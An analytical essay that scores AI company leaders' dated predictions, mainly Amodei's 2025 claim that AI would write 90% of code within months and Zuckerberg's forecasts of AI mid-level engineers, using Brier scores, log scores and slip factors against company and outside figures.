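# How AI company leaders' near-term predictions have turned out, and what that says about their AGI dates

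## What counts as a checkable prediction, and how one is scored

The heads of the companies that build the most capable AI systems regularly make public predictions about what those systems will do within months or a few years. Most of the best-known dated claims come from six of them: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI. Some of their predictions look only months ahead and are about a single trade, such as programming. Others extend to the end of the decade and are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most cognitive work. Many of the short-term dates have now passed, and those predictions are almost the only track record available to compare with the longer-term ones.

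These leaders see unreleased models, internal tests and training plans that outsiders do not. In October 2026 Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, told staff that the company had compared its own base model with OpenAI's "privately and confidentially" and had come out ahead with a quarter of the computing power, according to Mint's *Microsoft AI CEO claims its model beats OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 using less compute*, which drew on a Business Insider report. Hardly anyone outside the two companies could have run that comparison or can check it. Suleyman also had a reason to want the claim believed, because Microsoft wants to depend less on OpenAI.

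AI company leaders and their companies have a lot of money at stake. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 and was worth $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading, according to Huamani (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*, which adds that the company now faces shareholder pressure for profit. Amodei and his six co-founders each held 3.6% to 3.7% of the voting common shares before selling a small part, according to WOKV's *Who is Dario Amodei, the CEO of Anthropic?* The company has also committed to about $895 billion of computing capacity and infrastructure, against revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of the year (News, *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut*, 2026). Commitments that large depend on customers and investors who expect a great deal from AI. Musk's AI business is now part of SpaceX, which Moran (2026) calls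 a "rocket-and-AI company" in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, and which raised $85.7 billion when it listed in June.

A financial interest doesn't make a forecast false. Amodei said on the day of the listing that Anthropic would not bend to business pressure, and he has called for slower development. That would be an unusual way to promote a stock, though warnings of danger can also advertise how powerful the technology is. Scoring predictions is useful when the people making them have both inside knowledge and a financial interest.

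### Forecasts, targets, warnings and remarks about what is possible

A checkable prediction is a public statement with a date or period and an outcome that outsiders could in principle verify. Much of what company heads say doesn't meet this definition, and listeners often confuse four kinds of statement.

A forecast says that something will happen. It may include a hedge, a word such as "may" or "probably" that lowers the claimed probability without giving a figure. Altman's "I think AGI will probably get developed during this president's term," which appears in *2025 in AI predictions*, one of Jessica Taylor's yearly collections, is a forecast. Its deadline (January 2029) and hedge are clear enough, but the word AGI makes it hard to check.

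A company target is something a firm intends to build by a given date. The speaker sets the budget, can move staff to meet the date, and often decides what counts as having met it. Meeting a target therefore shows good execution more than foresight. Missing one is also weaker evidence of bad judgment than missing a forecast, because managers sometimes set targets they expect to miss. A statement can combine a target and a forecast. Zuckerberg said in 2025 that Meta was building coding agents and that he "would guess" AI would write most of the code for those efforts within 12 to 18 months. His guess is a forecast about a project he runs.

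A conditional warning is a prediction of what will happen if some condition is met, or if nobody acts. Anyone scoring one has to check whether the condition held before judging the outcome. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that if a slowdown gained the industry a year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability, and developers used the time for safety work, the risk of a serious failure would fall greatly. If there is no slowdown, nobody will learn whether he was right. A government that heeds a warning may also prevent the harm, in which case the absence of harm doesn't count against the person who gave the warning.

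Some remarks only say what is possible. Hassabis has said that "maybe we can cure all disease with the help of AI" within a decade or so, and Amodei marked Anthropic's listing by saying that sufficiently powerful AI "could compress a century of scientific and medical progress into a decade". Almost nothing could refute either remark if taken literally. *Vague verbiage in forecasting* quotes the psychologist Philip Tetlock's example of this problem, a "confident" forecast that aliens may attack the Earth tomorrow. But listeners seldom take a chief executive's "could" to mean only that something is possible, and chief executives presumably know this.

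### AGI, agents and time horizons

AGI has no agreed definition. The journalist Kevin Roose gives the usual one, a general-purpose system that can do "almost all cognitive tasks a human can do". Hassabis sets a higher bar, requiring a system that invents its own scientific hypotheses and could, for example, arrive at relativity from the information Einstein had. The AI researcher Andrew Critch prefers an economic test, in which AI can replace humans at lower cost in most jobs, with each job weighted by the power it carries. A system could pass one of these tests and fail another. Taylor finds the term decreasingly useful, so wants predictions that specify what would count.

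Anthropic prefers the term "powerful AI" and defines it by a list of abilities. Such a system would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines, use every interface available to a person doing digital work, reason on its own through tasks lasting hours, days or weeks, and interact with the physical world. The list is more definite than the word AGI, though it leaves open whether a system that meets most of the items would count. Musk speaks of "digital superintelligence", meaning AI smarter than any human at anything, which is a higher bar than any of these.

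An agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks. Where a chatbot would only list flights to Lisbon, an agent could book one, enter it in the calendar and file the receipt. People use the word for anything from a scripted assistant to a program that works unattended for a day, so a forecast about agents is hard to check unless it names the task.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, has tried to put a number on the difference. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in the time a skilled human needs, that the model completes at a given success rate. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model itself may need ten minutes. The same model has a shorter horizon at 80% than at 50%, but speakers tend to leave out the success rate. Suleyman gave none when he said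 in 2025 that systems able to act over "infinitely long time horizons" would basically exist by the end of 2026. Nor did the AI researcher Julian Schrittwieser when he predicted that models could work autonomously for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026.

### The Brier score and the log score

Weather forecasters met the scoring problem long before AI companies existed. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that under the usual systems a forecaster could do better by "playing the system" than by saying what he thought. Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, proposed a score that removed the temptation. For an event that either happens or does not, its modern form is

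$$\text{Brier score} = (p - o)^2$$

where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better: 0 for a confident forecast that comes true, 1 for a confident forecast that fails, and 0.25 for anyone who says 50%, whatever happens. (Brier's original version added up the squares for "rain" and "no rain", so it ran from 0 to 2.) For a series of forecasts, one takes the average.

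The log score uses only the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

$$\text{log score} = \begin{cases} \log_2 p & \text{if the event happens} \\ \log_2 (1-p) & \text{if it does not} \end{cases}$$

It is 0 at best and negative otherwise, so higher is better here. Some statisticians flip the sign.

Suppose that in January two analysts estimate the chance that a company will release a household robot by 31 December. Ann says 70% and Ben says 30%. The company doesn't release one by that date.

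| Forecaster | Probability given | Brier score | Log score (base 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 70% | (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 | log₂ 0.3 = −1.737 |
| Ben | 30% | (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 | log₂ 0.7 = −0.515 |

Ben scores better on both. The gap in log scores is 1.22 bits, using logarithms to base 2. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) uses the bit, a measure of information, to interpret the score. Here the gap means that Ben gave the actual outcome 7/3 times the probability that Ann did.

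Both rules are "proper", which means that a forecaster gets the best average score by stating her real belief. Suppose Ann thinks the chance is 70%. Her expected Brier score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 if she says 70%, 0.30 if she rounds up to 100% to sound decisive, and 0.25 if she says 50%. A simpler rule, which awards the probability placed on the correct outcome, lacks this property. The *Scores FAQ* of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, shows that with this rule, someone predicting whether a fair die will land on six would do better to say 5% than the true 17%.

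The choice between the Brier and log scores matters a good deal for company heads who say "for sure", because the two differ most on forecasts near 0% or 100%. Metaculus calculates that under the log score, using natural logarithms, a forecaster who moves from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 if the event happens and loses 2.3 if it does not. At 100% the possible loss is infinite. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) compares daily solar flare forecasts from 2016 and 2017. The Korean Space Weather Agency had a slightly better Brier score than Trinity College Dublin, 0.184 against 0.193, but an infinitely bad log score, because at least once it gave a forecast with complete certainty and was wrong. The economist Reinhard Selten thought it unacceptable to treat one such mistake as unforgivable. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*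 (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) reports that Good Judgment Open, a forecasting tournament, uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the log score.

### Why hit rates and single outcomes mislead

A hit rate, the most natural way to judge a forecaster, measures how often she was right but not how confident she was. Ann would have missed whether she had said 51% or 99%, but her Brier score would have been 0.26 in the first case and 0.98 in the second. Similarly, the Korean and Irish solar flare forecasts had nearly equal error rates, 27.3% and 27.5%, even though the gap between their log scores was infinite.

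Hit rates also favor cautious forecasters. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field that ends with predictions for the next twelve months, points out that predicting nothing unusual "would score well and say nothing". A forecaster who predicts every January that no household robot will appear that year can be right for a long time. Proper scores only partly fix this, because some questions are easier than others. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, concludes that there is no fair way to compare scores across different sets of events. This makes it hard to rank six executives who chose their own topics.

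A forecaster is calibrated if, over a whole series of forecasts, about 70% of the events to which she assigns a 70% chance actually happen. Ann's one failure is almost no evidence about her calibration, since even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would see about three in ten of her 70% forecasts fail. Luck can still affect the result a lot over ten forecasts. Someone whose 70% claims come true 70% of the time has about a 15% chance of getting five or fewer right out of ten, and someone whose 70% claims come true only half the time has about a 17% chance of getting seven or more right.

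Larger samples make it easier to tell which forecaster is better, but only slowly. In an example of MacKay's, one forecaster knows the true odds and a rival's probabilities are off by ten percentage points. The rival still scores better about 16% of the time over 100 questions, and about 2% of the time over 400. AI company heads have made far fewer well-known dated claims than that. Those claims are also a biased sample of everything the speakers have said, because people mostly repeat the bold ones.

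A single outcome carries meaningful information, though it is far from proof. If somebody starts out trusting Ann's and Ben's estimates equally, the missing robot should raise the weight on Ben's from 50% to 70%.

Some philosophers and economists have doubted that a one-off event has a probability. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) trace this doubt to Mill and Keynes and contrast it with the view that every event is unique in some respect, so its probability depends on the class of events one compares it with. Their own work shows that people can learn to forecast unique geopolitical events more accurately, which would be hard to explain if such probabilities were meaningless. The arrival of AGI is a harder case than an election because nobody agrees on what it resembles.

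### From a remark to a verdict

The State of AI Report is a useful model for scoring predictions. It gives each forecast a named event, a threshold and a deadline, never edits the wording after publication, and explains every verdict. It counts 33 of its 69 forecasts from 2018 to 2025 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses, which is a success rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for the partly right ones. The report grades its own forecasts, and it advises readers to be suspicious of the ones it marks partly right.

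Predictions made in interviews come without resolution criteria, the rules for what evidence would make them true or false. Whoever scores one later has to reconstruct the criteria, usually knowing how things turned out, and can easily bias the score without meaning to. The best protection is to put every claim through the same steps in the same order.

Scoring a prediction starts with the speaker's exact words and their date, because headlines drop hedges and conditions. The time allowed runs from the day of the statement, and if the speaker gave a range, the deadline is the end of that range. The next step is to record the hedge and the probability it implies. If the speaker gave a probability, that figure is used. Otherwise the hedge gives only a range of probabilities, since people attach very different odds to words like "likely". A plain "will" implies high confidence, though few speakers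 would accept 100% if pressed.

Each claim then gets two verdicts, one under a strict reading and one under a charitable reading. The strict reading is what an ordinary listener would take the claim to mean, with its widest natural scope. The charitable reading gives the claim the narrowest scope and weakest sense that its words and context allow. If a chief executive says that "AI will write most emails by next summer", the strict reading covers emails in general, and the charitable one might cover first drafts at his own firm. Only context from the time of the claim counts, so the speaker can't add a restriction after the deadline.

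An independent measurement of an outcome carries more weight than a company's figure for its own operations, if it measures what the speaker predicted. The company's figure may be accurate, but the company chose what to count, and outsiders can rarely repeat the count. All verdicts are as of 4 December 2026, and a claim with a later deadline stays open however settled it looks.

The slip factor measures how late an event came by dividing the time it actually took by the time predicted. If somebody forecasts a thing within six months and it takes fifteen, the slip factor is 2.5. Scoring a late event only as a "miss" leaves out the size of the delay. In 2023 the State of AI Report predicted that some group would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model within a year. The report marked this as a miss, but it happened later. The report attributes its misses more to timing than to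 direction. If an event still hasn't happened, dividing the time elapsed so far by the time predicted gives only a lower limit on the slip factor, so an average over completed events leaves out what may be the worst misses.

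## Amodei, March 2025: AI will write 90% of code in three to six months

On 10 March 2025, in an interview at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, Dario Amodei made what is probably the best-known short-range forecast by any head of an AI company. Michael Froman, the council's president, had asked him about jobs, and whether AI would let people do far more than before or leave everyone "sitting on their sofa collecting UBI" (universal basic income). Amodei expected a complicated mix of the two. He used programming as his example because it was one of the areas where AI was making the most progress.

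According to the Council on Foreign Relations transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei said a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" was not far off, adding, "I think we'll be there in three to six months". He was less definite about the following spring, saying that in twelve months "we may be in a world" with AI "writing essentially all of the code".

In the next part of his answer, which people quote much less often, Amodei said a programmer would still have to specify what the software was for, settle the overall design, fit the new code to code others had written, and judge whether the result was secure. He expected human programmers to become more productive as long as AI was bad at some of those things. Eventually AI would take over "all those little islands" as well, but he gave no date. So he did not say that nine in ten programmers would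 be out of work by September, though many listeners understandably heard it that way because he was answering a question about jobs.

The first half of the forecast was due by 10 September 2025, the end of Amodei's three-to-six-month range, and the second half by 10 March 2026. He hedged the first half lightly, with "I think", and the second heavily, with "may". He gave no probability for either, though a few minutes earlier he had put his confidence at "maybe 70 or 80 percent" in a much bigger forecast, that AI would match Nobel Prize winners within two to four years.

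He also didn't say whose code he meant. "What we are finding" suggests Anthropic's own engineers, while "the world" and the question about jobs suggest programmers everywhere. An ordinary listener would have understood the second, so the strict reading covers all code. He didn't define writing code either. A model may draft a function that a programmer then rewrites, or produce a script that somebody runs once and deletes. Software companies mostly care about merged code, which has been added to the shared code base that colleagues use and customers eventually run. AI's share can vary widely depending on which of these is counted.

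### All code, and code at large firms

Nobody counts all the code in the world, so any test of the strict reading relies on surveys and guesses. After the six months were up, The Information, a technology news site, checked the forecast by asking Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. The reply began "Grade: F (Failed Prediction)" and cited industry surveys to estimate that AI generated about 40% of all code, and only 20% to 25% of the code that reached production. A chatbot's summary of surveys is poor evidence, but the true share would have to be more than double the 40% estimate for the forecast to be right.

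The evidence more favorable to Amodei's prediction covers small parts of the industry. Rahul Sonwalkar, who runs a startup called Julius AI, told the same site that he wouldn't be surprised if AI wrote or first drafted 90% of frontend code, the part of a website or app that users see. Garry Tan, the head of the startup investor Y Combinator, said that AI had written at least 95% of the code at about a quarter of the startups in its Winter 2025 group, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code*. The other three quarters were below that level, even though the group consisted of very young companies with little old code to maintain and good reason to try the new tools. The same article cites a projection by Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer and also an insider, that AI would generate 95% of all code within five years,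 a slightly higher share than Amodei predicted but over ten times his six months.

Large firms report their own figures. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in April 2025 that AI was generating about 30% of the company's code (Fortune, 2026). He spoke a month after Amodei, so his figure shows where Microsoft started more than where it was in September. Fortune added in January 2026 that reported figures were generally much lower outside the leading AI labs. Google put the AI-generated share of its new code at about 25% in late 2024, and later at 50% and then 75%. Even 75% is below Amodei's 90%, and Google builds frontier models and has its own coding tools.

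The forecast therefore failed for all code and for merged code at large firms, and on the available numbers it wasn't close.

### Greenblatt's adjudication

In October 2025, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt tested the forecast on Anthropic's own code, where it was most likely to hold. His post for Redwood Research, *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, is the most careful attempt to settle the question, partly because he stated his criteria. He counted the kind of code that Anthropic's employees write or might otherwise have written, probably measured by what they merge. He excluded code that models produce during their own training, data made for training, and probably one-off code that nobody merges. He gave AI full credit for code that nobody would have bothered to write without it, as long as it was the sort of code a person might have written. This last rule favors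 Amodei because it lets a large amount of easily produced extra code count toward the 90%.

Greenblatt concluded that AI was writing roughly 50% of the merged lines across the company, and around 90% on a minority of teams. He thought the company-wide share was probably closer to 90% than to 50% if one counted all useful code, including scripts run only once. But he thought this was hard to measure, and doubted that most people would take "the code" to mean all useful code.

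The first two figures can both be true. Suppose AI writes 90% of the code on teams that produce 40% of Anthropic's code, and 25% of the code on all other teams. The company-wide share is then 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 25% = 51%, but an engineer on one of the first teams could honestly say that AI writes 90% of the code.

The 50% is Greenblatt's estimate, made without access to Anthropic's repositories. He based it on Amodei's public remarks and on private conversations with employees, which readers cannot check. He had also predicted that the forecast would fail, so he had a small stake in the verdict. Another Anthropic employee had claimed 90% at The Curve, an AI conference, and Greenblatt called that claim "straightforwardly false". Some readers thought his own estimate was too high. A developer with more than twenty years' experience commented under *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by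 AIs?* that even 50% seemed far too high, while another found it plausible because AI's share of his own code had probably reached that level a few months before.

So the forecast also failed for merged code at Anthropic, unless Greenblatt's estimate was badly wrong. It may have come true on time if we count all code of any use at Anthropic, including throwaway scripts. That is about the most charitable reasonable reading, and nobody has published a count that would show whether the forecast met it.

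### How Amodei described the result

Amodei has defended the forecast several times and kept changing its scope. In September 2025, just as the six months ended, he said that Claude was writing "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic. He said people thought the forecast had been falsified "because we didn't fire 90% of the engineers". He had a point that keeping the engineers didn't falsify the forecast, but he couldn't claim that the share had reached 90% while allowing that it might be 70%.

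Amodei went further the next month, in a conversation with Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce. He said the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and a number of companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all the code at Anthropic, Amodei said this was true "on many teams" but not uniformly. That answer is quite close to Greenblatt's finding and contradicts Amodei's first statement, but the first statement is the one that spread. For example, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East put the 90% in its headline as a fact about the company's code.

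Greenblatt thought the journalists had behaved reasonably and Amodei should have corrected himself clearly. He was less troubled by the bold forecast than by Amodei's reluctance to admit it had failed, since Anthropic also wants the public to trust its warnings about dangerous capabilities. He advised putting little weight on Amodei's off-the-cuff remarks, even on simple facts like this one, and more on specific claims in the company's formal documents. He also noted that people often misquote Amodei, especially by dropping the "may" from the twelve-month claim.

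Early in 2026, in the interview *Dario Amodei*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked what it meant to be "almost there" in software engineering. Amodei returned to his forecast, which he remembered making eight or nine months earlier, though it was closer to eleven. "That happened, at least at some places," he said, naming Anthropic and many people who use its models. He also called the share of lines written by AI "a very weak criterion". The later stages on his scale are AI writing 100% of the lines, then AI doing 90% and 100% of everything software engineers do today, such as setting up computing clusters and testing features, and much later a 90% fall in demand for engineers.

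The scale is useful, and it fits what he told Froman about the work that programmers would keep. But the forecast can't have meant only that AI would write 90% of the code "at least at some places", because that was already true when he made it in March 2025. Tan's figure was for companies that Y Combinator was funding that same winter.

### Anthropic's figures for 2026

Anthropic's later numbers come from company documents, as Greenblatt had wanted. In a June 2026 paper, Anthropic said Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, SmarterX reported. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, so AI was writing very little of the company's merged code when Amodei made his forecast. If Greenblatt is right, the share rose to about half in seven months, which is a huge change. Amodei correctly predicted the rise but expected it to happen faster than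 it did.

In the prospectus for its stock market listing, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its code base in September 2026, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. The article also reports that the value of Anthropic's own use of Claude, at the prices customers pay, grew more than 250-fold between January and September 2026. In April, it first exceeded the company's monthly spending on staff, excluding stock awards. Much of the growth in AI coding at Anthropic evidently came after both of Amodei's dates had passed.

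A prospectus is a better source than a remark on stage because securities law punishes false statements in it. But Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that Anthropic did not define "contribution", which could mean a line, an edit or a whole set of changes. Anthropic also did not disclose how much of Claude's code goes into production without human changes. It warned investors that several of its operating figures come from internal systems and that no third party has verified them. Anthropic sells Claude Code, a programming agent, so the 90% figure also helps promote its product.

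| Period | What the figure covers | AI's share | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Code at Microsoft | about 30% | Nadella, in Fortune |
| October 2025 | Merged lines at Anthropic | about 50% | Greenblatt's estimate for Redwood Research |
| May 2026 | Merged code at Anthropic | more than 80% | Anthropic, in SmarterX |
| September 2026 | Contributions to Anthropic's code base | more than 90% | Anthropic's prospectus, in Business Standard |

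The figures in the last three rows rise, but they may not measure the same thing. Greenblatt estimated lines of code, while Anthropic counted "contributions" in September without defining them.

### A share of a growing total

In March 2026, a year after the forecast, the technology blogger John Gruber revisited it in Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026). He had put it in his calendar because he expected it to look laughable, but he concluded that it "may well be true" that AI was by then generating 90% of new lines of code, or even more. He gave no count to support this. Even if he was right, nobody had shown that the share reached 90% before then, about six months after the forecast's deadline.

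Gruber thought that people might be writing about as many lines of code as a year before, while AI produced perhaps ten times as many on top, for apps and services that nobody would have built otherwise. AI's share would then be 10/11, or 91%, even though programmers were writing about as much as before. Amodei's words suggest instead a fixed amount of code, with AI taking over lines that people would otherwise have written.

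The previous autumn, a reader commenting on *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* argued that "the denominator isn't fixed", because if a tool is good at one kind of code, people will ask for more of that kind. The reader gave automated tests as an example, and others mentioned plotting scripts and error handling. One commenter had often seen small changes in which such extras had five times as many lines as the code that did the job, though he thought the extras usually had some value. Another imagined nine simple web apps written entirely by AI and one code base of valuable algorithms written mostly by hand. AI would have written 90% of the code there and very little of the part that mattered most.

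Anthropic's total code output grew to roughly 8 times its 2021–2025 baseline, according to a June article in Fortune (2026). If the staff had still written as much code by hand in total as before, AI's share would have been 7/8, or 87.5%, which is consistent with the company's figure of "more than 80%" for May. Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* reports that commits (saved sets of changes) per engineer rose about 5.1-fold between December 2025 and May 2026. Agents spread rapidly as output grew. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, the agents that employees directed worked six hours for every hour of employee time, and that individual employees produced more as they adopted the new tools.

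Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports that, according to the prospectus, engineers produced on average more than 45 times as much code per day in the three months to 30 September 2026 as in 2024. This is hard to reconcile with AI writing just over 90% of the code. If AI wrote 90% of 45 units, people wrote the other 4.5, so each engineer would be writing more than four times as much code by hand as in 2024. Yet Anthropic also told investors that its engineers increasingly direct and review Claude's work and no longer write code line by line. For an engineer to write no more by hand than in 2024, Claude's share would have to be at least 44/45, or about 98%. So either "more than 90%" considerably understates Claude's share of lines, or Anthropic measured contributions in something other than lines.

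This makes a 90% share less of an achievement than it sounds, though it doesn't change the verdict on Amodei's forecast, which was about AI's share of code. Greenblatt guessed that a 90% share would make engineers less than twice as productive, and whether the extra code has led to more useful software is a separate question.

### What the miss costs

Amodei gave no probability for the 90%, so any score has to begin with a guess at one. Greenblatt placed his median in the middle of the range, at 4.5 months, and read him as giving about 65% to the event happening within six months. Suppose that a rival had said 25%. By 10 September 2025 AI was not writing 90% of the code, so the Brier scores are 0.65² = 0.42 for Amodei and 0.25² = 0.06 for the rival. The rival gave 75% to what happened and Amodei 35%, which makes the difference in log scores

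$$\log_2 \frac{0.75}{0.35} \approx 1.1 \text{ bits}.$$

Greenblatt thought he would have won "a little over 1 bit" from Amodei if he had written down a full set of probabilities at the time. Someone who trusted Amodei and the rival equally in March 2025 should have moved to about 32% on Amodei and 68% on the rival, a real but moderate loss of credibility for Amodei. If the forecast had come true, Amodei would have gained about 1.4 bits on the rival.

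The 65% is a lenient reading because it implies that Amodei saw a 35% chance of the prediction not coming true within six months. Few people who say "I think we'll be there in three to six months" have that much doubt. If his words meant 90%, his Brier score is 0.81 and he loses about 2.9 bits to the rival. The size of the penalty therefore depends more on the probability assigned to "I think" than on what happened at Anthropic.

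The slip factor measures how late the event was, which is another thing bits don't measure. In October 2025, Greenblatt expected AI to be writing 90% of Anthropic's merged code 9 to 15 months after the forecast. Dividing by the forecast's implied median of 4.5 months gives a slip factor between 2 and 3.3.

Anthropic's own figures suggest a longer delay. They put AI's share of code at more than 80% in May 2026, 14 months after the forecast, and more than 90% in September, 18 months after it. If the May share was below 90%, Anthropic passed 90% between those two months, and the slip factor is between 3.1 and 4. Greenblatt, the skeptic, would then also have been too optimistic, or right only at the far end of his range.

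The "more than 80%" figure is a minimum, so it doesn't show that Anthropic was still below 90% in May. Amodei told Patel in early 2026 that his prediction had already come true at Anthropic. If so, it took at most 11 months, a slip factor of no more than 2.4. But Anthropic's wording in June is evidence against this, since a company that sells a coding agent would have had every reason to report 90% if it could. The best estimate for Anthropic is a slip factor of 3 to 4, assuming that the September contributions are comparable with merged lines.

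Nearly 21 months after the forecast, no one has shown that AI writes 90% of all code, or 90% of the code at large firms as a group. If Google, for example, has not passed 90% since it reported 75%, its slip factor is already above 4.6 and still growing.

### "Essentially all of the code" by March 2026

The twelve-month claim needs a separate score because it sets a higher bar and is worded much less confidently. On 10 March 2026, AI was not writing essentially all of the code in the world or at large firms. It was probably not doing so at Anthropic either, since two months later the company reported a share of only more than 80%.

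In January 2026 Fortune covered claims by Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, and by an OpenAI employee who posts as roon, that AI was now writing 100% of the code. That may well have been true of their own work, but as a description of a whole company it doesn't fit the later figures. Even on the Claude Code team, Claude was writing only about 90% of the code in October 2026, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026). Amodei did not tell Patel that the twelve-month claim had come true. He treated 100% of the lines as a separate stage after 90%, with "a big difference in productivity" between the two.

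Amodei was counting his dates from the day he spoke, and hardly anyone in the room would have added them together. But "and then in twelve months" could also mean twelve months after the 90%, which would move the deadline to as late as September 2026. If the growth in code per engineer does mean that Claude was writing about 98% of the lines by then, his twelve-month claim came true at Anthropic on that reading.

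Read strictly, the twelve-month claim missed for all three populations. But Amodei said "may", and on a charitable reading that only means the outcome was possible, so the claim couldn't miss. If "may" meant a probability of about 40%, his Brier score is 0.16, and he loses about 0.6 bits on the log score to a rival who said 10%. He would have lost about half as much on this claim as on the claim that AI would write 90% of code, although the world was further from meeting this one when it came due.

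## Zuckerberg and Amodei on AI doing the work of software engineers

Writing code is only part of a software engineer's job. Zuckerberg and Amodei have both predicted when AI will take over the whole job. Those predictions bear more directly on AGI than predictions about the share of code AI writes, but they are harder to score because companies don't count finished engineering work the way they count code.

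### From lines of code to jobs

Early in 2026, Amodei described his scale of progress in programming to Patel and complained that people had repeatedly misunderstood his predictions. The table places his and Zuckerberg's dated claims on that scale and gives the last day each speaker allowed for his claim to come true.

| Stage | Who predicted it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| AI writes most of the lines (below the start of Amodei's scale) | Zuckerberg, April 2025, for some Meta projects | 29 October 2026 |
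| AI writes 90% of the lines | Amodei, March 2025 | 10 September 2025 |
| AI writes all the lines | Amodei, March 2025 ("may") | 10 March 2026 |
| AI does 90% of an engineer's tasks | Zuckerberg, January 2025, for a mid-level engineer | 31 December 2025 |
| | Amodei, January 2026 ("most") | 20 January 2027 |
| AI does all of today's tasks | Amodei, January 2026 ("maybe all") | 20 January 2027 |
| Demand for engineers falls by 90% | Amodei, undated | none |

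Some of these placements are approximate, because "most" could mean 51% of an engineer's tasks as easily as 90%, and a mid-level engineer's tasks are easier than a senior engineer's.

It is also unclear which tasks count as part of the job, and Patel and Amodei didn't quite agree on this. Patel said that engineers also write long memos about a grand vision, which an AI trained on checkable problems might never learn to do. Amodei replied that writing such memos was the company's job, not the engineer's, though he accepted that writing design documents counts.

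Amodei also said that engineers would still have work when AI did all the tasks they do today, because they could move on to higher-level ones such as managing.

### A mid-level engineer in 2025

Zuckerberg made his first claim in January 2025 on the podcast *The Joe Rogan Experience*. He said that "probably in 2025" Meta and the other companies working on it would have an AI that could "effectively be a sort of midlevel engineer" at a company, one that "can write code". Sportskeeda (2025) has the longest verbatim quotation, and Fortune (2025) quotes the passage in almost the same words. Zuckerberg expected this AI to be very expensive to run at first. He also said that AI engineers would eventually write much of the code in Meta's apps, but he gave no date.

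On an earnings call the same month, Zuckerberg raised the standard slightly, to the coding and problem-solving abilities of "around a good mid-level engineer". *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming* (Fore, 2025) reports that he also acknowledged the dramatic change might not come until 2026.

Four weeks after the deadline, Meta's chief financial officer, Susan Li, told investors that output per engineer had risen 30% since the start of 2025, mostly because of coding agents, and that the output of "power users" had risen 80% in a year (Axios' *Zuck's vision for an AI-powered workforce* (2026)). She was describing engineers who got more done with agents. A 30% gain is substantial, equivalent to 30 extra engineers for every hundred on the payroll. But a company with a working artificial engineer could copy it as often as it liked, and would have gained far more unless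 the copies cost too much to run.

METR's tests of other companies' models show what was available outside Meta. In METR's January 2026 table, Claude Opus 4.5, one of the strongest models of late 2025, had a 50% time horizon of 320 minutes. METR later fixed a problem that had inflated recent values by up to 20%, so the model was succeeding about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person four or five hours. Mid-level engineers, by comparison, handle projects that take weeks.

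On a strict reading, Zuckerberg's forecast was wrong, because no AI at Meta or elsewhere was doing a mid-level engineer's job at the end of 2025. On a charitable reading, based on the words "effectively", "sort of" and "can write code", he predicted only that an AI could write code about as well as such an engineer when given a well-defined task. That probably came true. Three weeks after the deadline, Amodei said that some of Anthropic's engineers no longer wrote any code themselves. They still did the rest of the job, which included editing the model's code and doing "the things around it".

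### Most of the code for Meta's AI projects

Zuckerberg's second claim is narrower than commonly understood. In Patel's interview, *Mark Zuckerberg — AI will write most Meta code in 18 months*, he describes a coding agent and an AI research agent that Meta was building to advance Llama, its family of language models at the time. He then guesses that within 12 to 18 months AI will write most of the code "going toward these efforts". The interview's title extends that guess to code across the whole company.

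Zuckerberg meant AI that takes a goal, runs tests, finds problems and writes better code than "the average very good person on the team". He excluded autocomplete, which finishes a section of code that a person has started. The interview came out on or just before 29 April 2025, the date of a post that Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg 'predicts' AI will write most of Meta's code* (2025) reproduces, so the period he predicted ended around 29 October 2026.

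Engadget accused Zuckerberg of moving the goal posts since January, which is only partly fair. In January he had predicted when AI would reach a certain level of skill, but not when it would write a given share of code, so his April claim about that share didn't replace an earlier date. But he had also promised an AI like a mid-level engineer for 2025, and in April he described one better than a very good engineer as something for 2026. A listener could reasonably hear the two as the same promise with a later date.

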